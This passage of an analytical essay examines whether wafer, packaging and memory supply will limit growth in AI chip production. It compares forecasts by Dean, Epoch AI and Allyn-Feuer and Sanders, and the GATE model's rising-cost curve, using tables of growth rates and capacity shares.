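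Wafers seemed plentiful when Dean made the forecast. AI processors had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and those lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 65% to about 25% a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the output of computing power would then grow by 69% a year.

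Epoch AI's 2024 projection covers a longer period, up to 2030, and a wider range. It projects that production of AI processors will grow by 30 to 100% a year and leading-edge wafer production by 5 to 20%. The lower part of the processor range comes from TSMC's forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50% a year. Epoch AI attributed some of that growth to rising prices and estimated that the number of processors would grow by about 35% a year. A similar adjustment to AMD's forecast for data-centre chips gave about 60%, and recent growth in CoWoS capacity had reached 100%.

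The top of this range could not last much beyond 2030. Two million H100s, the projected shipments for 2024, would have used about 3% of TSMC's 3nm and 5nm wafers. If shipments doubled every year while wafer production grew by 12.5%, AI processors would use the entire supply by 2030. In its main projection, Epoch assumes a share of around 20%. Epoch also considers an extreme case in which TSMC makes only AI processors at 5nm and below, which raises the computing power available for training about tenfold. Using all of the wafers instead of 20% accounts for only a fivefold increase, so the rest presumably comes from removing the limits on packaging and memory.

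### How long reallocation could continue

Epoch AI later estimated how much of the supply of the main components the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. It estimated the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue at each node by estimated wafer prices and adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. It then calculated how many wafers, packages and memory stacks the four companies' chips required.

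| Component, 2025 | World supply | Share used by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers at 3–5nm | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |

Each supply figure covers a period slightly earlier than the calendar year, because a logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished processor ships. The shares are probably a little too low, because the estimate leaves out chips that Google and Amazon had in production.

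AI companies could gain little by taking packaging capacity from other users. If they already had 90% of it, the remaining 10% would raise their output by only 11%. They had more room to take logic wafers, because 88% of those still went to other products. But AI chips' share of logic wafers was growing faster than Dean had assumed. Starting from a 3% share in 2023, Dean's figures for chip area and fab expansion give a share of about 7% in 2025, below the 12% that AI chips took.

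The formula for how long a product can outgrow total capacity shows how long the remaining wafers would last. If wafers for AI grow by 65% a year and capacity by the 14% that SEMI forecasts, AI's share rises by a factor of 1.65 ÷ 1.14 = 1.45 each year. Starting from 12%, it reaches 100% after:

ln(1 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(1.65 ÷ 1.14) = 5.7 years

That would be around 2031. If wafers for AI doubled every year, it would take 3.8 years.

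| Growth in wafers for AI | Capacity grows 5% a year | Capacity grows 14% a year | Capacity grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 9.9 years | 16.1 years | 26.5 years |
| 65% a year | 4.7 years | 5.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 100% a year | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 4.2 years |

When AI grows quickly, faster fab construction delays the limit only slightly. If AI grows 65% a year, raising the growth of fab capacity from 5% to 20% a year delays it by two years.

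These are upper estimates, because other customers will pay to keep some of the wafers. If AI could take at most half of the wafers, it would reach that limit after 3.9 years at 65% growth and 2.5 years at 100%.

### Why one node fills sooner

The 12% share covers several generations of manufacturing process, but chip designers tend to move to the same new node at about the same time. A chip designed for N3 would have to be redesigned for an N5 line, and would then be slower or use more power. A new node also starts with little capacity, so a few large customers can fill it. Epoch AI notes that Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2023.

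AI chips are now doing the same. They accounted for just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. If N3 output grew by 14% a year and AI's use of it by 65%, AI chips would take up all of N3's output in 1.4 years. At those rates, their share would be 87% in 2027, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis forecast.

Dean's expectation that wafers would not limit AI chips before 2028 was therefore too optimistic for N3, where a shortage appeared in 2026. But the AI chips in the forecast would use only about a fifth of the total 3–5nm supply in 2027. AI computing can still grow when one node is full, because designers can keep some processors on N5, and TSMC can convert older lines or expand N2. However, relying on an older node slows the improvement in performance per unit of silicon, so the same computing power takes more wafers.

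### Growth after reallocation ends

Once AI chip production uses all the leading-edge wafers available to it, it can grow only as fast as leading-edge capacity. Maintaining the earlier growth rate would require fabs to expand far faster than any producer of comparable size has managed.

| Case | Growth per year | Starting capacity (wpm, 200mm equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Required if wafers for AI keep growing 65% a year | 65% | 1.3 million |
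| Required if wafers for AI keep doubling | 100% | 1.0 million |
| World, 2004–2007 | 13% | 6.4 million |
| China, 2018–2021 | 17% | 2.2 million |
| TSMC, 2014–2018 | 10–12% | 1.5 million |
| SMIC, 2022–2025 | 14% | 714,000 |
| CXMT, 2020–2026 | 44% | 90,000 |

(The starting capacities in the first two rows assume that 3–5nm wafer supply grows by 14% a year from its 2025 level until AI chips use all of it.)

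Growth of 65% a year from 1.3 million wafers a month would mean adding capacity for about 870,000 wafers a month in the first year and 1.4 million in the second. The entire industry added an average of 940,000 a year in 2004–2007, and those wafers needed far fewer processing steps. Capacity below 120nm grew by 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2007, but capacity at older processes was shrinking. Chipmakers can convert older lines only while they have suitable ones left.

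Dean's slower rate of 25% a year is much easier to reconcile with the record. If AI chips use a fifth of 3–5nm wafers in 2027 and capacity grows by 15% a year, shifting wafers from other products to AI chips could sustain 25% growth for more than 15 years. Dean's slowdown therefore comes earlier than the total supply of advanced-node wafers would require.

Computing power would keep growing even with no reallocation left. If capacity grew by 14% a year and performance per unit of silicon by 35%, output would double every 1.6 years. That is growth of 54% a year, equal to the best five-year rate in the Federal Reserve's index. For output to keep growing by 125% a year while capacity grew by 14%, performance per unit of silicon would have to nearly double every year.

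### Whether the record is a ceiling

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give one of the most detailed arguments that chip production will hold AI back. They estimate the probability that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs, and treat the supply of chips and electricity as one of ten hurdles. Because nobody knows how much computing such AI would need, they consider seven levels of demand for wafers, which they treat as equally likely, and estimate the odds that industry could meet each one. The average is 51%, which falls to 46% when they include the odds of building the necessary power plants.

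The table shows four of their seven levels. The last column is a recalculation based on their estimate that the world produces about 2 million 5nm wafers a year.

| Wafers for AI per year | Growth needed over 15 years | Their odds of success | Growth in world 5nm output needed if AI used all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17% a year | 90% | none |
| 2 million | 36% a year | 50% | none |
| 20 million | 58% a year | 10% | 17% a year |
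| 200 million | 85% a year | 5% | 36% a year |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measure growth from Nvidia's production in early 2023, which they put at roughly 20,000 wafers a year, so their growth rates look extreme beside the industry's record. Reaching two million wafers a year from that base would require 36% annual growth, although the world already made that many. As they acknowledge, reallocating existing capacity to Nvidia could alone, in theory, raise its output about a hundredfold.

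AI chips have already passed the lowest level in the table. The four companies in Epoch's estimate used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. Even if Nvidia used only half of them, its use had grown tenfold in about two years, unless the original estimate was too low. A ceiling could still hold at the higher levels, since producing 20 million wafers a year would require world output to grow by 17% a year for 15 years, and China sustained that rate for three.

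Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their pessimism partly on lead times. Nvidia can supply an extra thousand processors within months, but an order for ten million would have to wait for new fabs. An order for a billion would also require more toolmakers, engineers and power plants. Companies can do much of this work in parallel, but they cannot install a machine before someone has built the tools that make it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the chip shortage as evidence. It cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021, yet chipmakers could not meet demand within three years.

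The shortage is good evidence of delays in adding capacity but weaker evidence of a permanent limit on growth. Many of the chips in short supply were cheap ones made in old fabs, whereas AI companies pay much more per wafer and want more wafers for years ahead.

Equipment figures in the same paper show how growth slows when suppliers do not increase their output. About 150 EUV machines existed in 2022, and ASML planned to deliver around 60 in 2023, which would have increased the total by 40%. If ASML kept delivering 60 a year and none wore out, annual growth would fall to 15% by 2027.

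Historical growth rates may also understate how fast chipmakers could have expanded. Before 2008 they often stopped expanding because demand was weak, and Dean's report of partly empty N5 and N3 lines suggests that demand was still limiting production at some advanced nodes in 2023. If companies never tried to grow faster, we can't tell from their record whether they could have, or by how much.

AI might also attract far more money than chipmaking ever has. A calculation by Epoch AI assumes that people's consumption stays constant until AI automates the whole economy, then becomes unlimited. If people discount the future by 2% a year, they would give up 26% of their consumption each year for automation to arrive in 20 years instead of 30. In the United States, that would be about $4.7 trillion a year, more than 30 times what SEMI expects the world's chipmakers to spend on 300mm equipment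 in 2026.

Epoch calls these assumptions aggressive, and the calculation treats the benefits as certain. It shows that enormous investment could be worthwhile for society, but an individual chipmaker still risks being left with idle fabs. Governments could remove some of that risk by guaranteeing purchases or paying for fabs themselves. Even then, extra money would add little output before 2029.

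The growth of solar power gives some support to the optimists. According to Epoch, installed solar capacity grew about 50% a year from 2001 to 2010, multiplying almost 40-fold. However, solar panels are much simpler to make than advanced chips, and growth slowed as the industry became larger. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the growth rate at a little above 20% a year.

AI might speed up chipmaking by planning construction, training technicians and finding the causes of defects much faster than people can, and robots could help build fabs. But some steps would still take time. Engineers improve yields by running real wafers, which can take months to pass through a fab, and existing simulations cannot predict how thousands of process steps will interact. New machines need assembly, calibration and long tests. Robots may add little inside advanced fabs, where automated systems already do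 most of the work except maintenance and repair.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that sufficiently capable AI would probably arrive too late in the period to 2043 to help much. They also doubt that early systems would immediately solve problems that thousands of skilled people have worked on for decades. Both points depend on when such AI arrives and how capable it is. If it arrived in the late 2020s, it would have more than a decade before 2043 to redesign machines, improve simulations and train workers.

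Faster construction alone would speed up capacity growth only temporarily. Suppose capacity grows by 14% a year and AI cuts two years from the time between deciding to build a fab and running it at full output. Capacity would end up 30% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.14² = 1.30), but its growth rate would then return to 14%.

AI 2027 doesn't assume that AI will transform chip manufacturing before 2028, and the forecast of wafer capacity includes no gain from AI. Dean does expect automated research to raise average performance per unit of silicon in 2027 from 2.2 times that of the H100 to 2.4 times, mainly through specialised chips for running AI models. A scenario in which chip production keeps growing by 65% a year into the 2030s would need either a gain in wafer capacity from AI or a much larger building programme than any now planned.

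### Rising costs instead of a fixed limit

A model can also represent limits on supply without capping the growth rate. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), which simulates how investment in AI affects the economy, lets the stock of computing hardware grow at any speed, but faster growth is steeply more expensive. The model's planner buys more computing power as long as the expected benefits justify the cost.

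Let *x* be the amount of computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. The equation in *GATE* implies that the average price of the additions, relative to their price without supply problems, is:

Price multiple = ((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χax*)

The parameter *a* (default 2 years) sets how soon fast growth becomes expensive, and *χ* (default 4) sets how steeply the cost then rises.

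| Addition to the stock in one year | Average price multiple | Price multiple for the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

These additions include replacements for hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete, at the model's assumed rate of 30% a year. Net growth is therefore lower than the figures in the first column.

The defaults are informed guesses. Epoch AI chose two years because a study of 635 fab projects found that going from construction to production took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. It made costs rise more steeply than for ordinary capital because the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand. The permitted ranges are wide enough to change the result substantially. Adding 50% to the stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price with the mildest settings and 24 times with the harshest.

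The default curve looks too steep for recent years. Dean estimates that the stock of AI computing power roughly doubled in 2024, while the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent fell from $50,000 to $40,000. The equation gives a tenfold price rise for a doubling, and better chips can explain only a small part of that gap. Reallocation probably explains the rest, because TSMC could supply more AI processors from existing fabs and buyers did not have to pay for a matching expansion of wafer capacity. Once reallocation ends, the true curve could become much steeper.

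The same curve can give a rough idea of the cost of record growth in wafer capacity, though Epoch AI designed it for computing hardware. If it applied to 300mm fabs, raising capacity growth from 8% to 16% a year would multiply total spending by 2.5. Equipment spending in 2027, which SEMI forecasts at $173 billion, would rise to about $430 billion, or $346 billion if the price per unit of capacity stayed the same.

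Assuming rising costs is more realistic than assuming a fixed ceiling over ten or fifteen years, because equipment makers have time to expand and higher prices give them the money to do so. The assumption is less realistic over two or three years, because a buyer in the model who pays enough can have the additional computing power immediately. In practice, no price would bring a fab that TSMC starts in late 2026 to full output in 2027.
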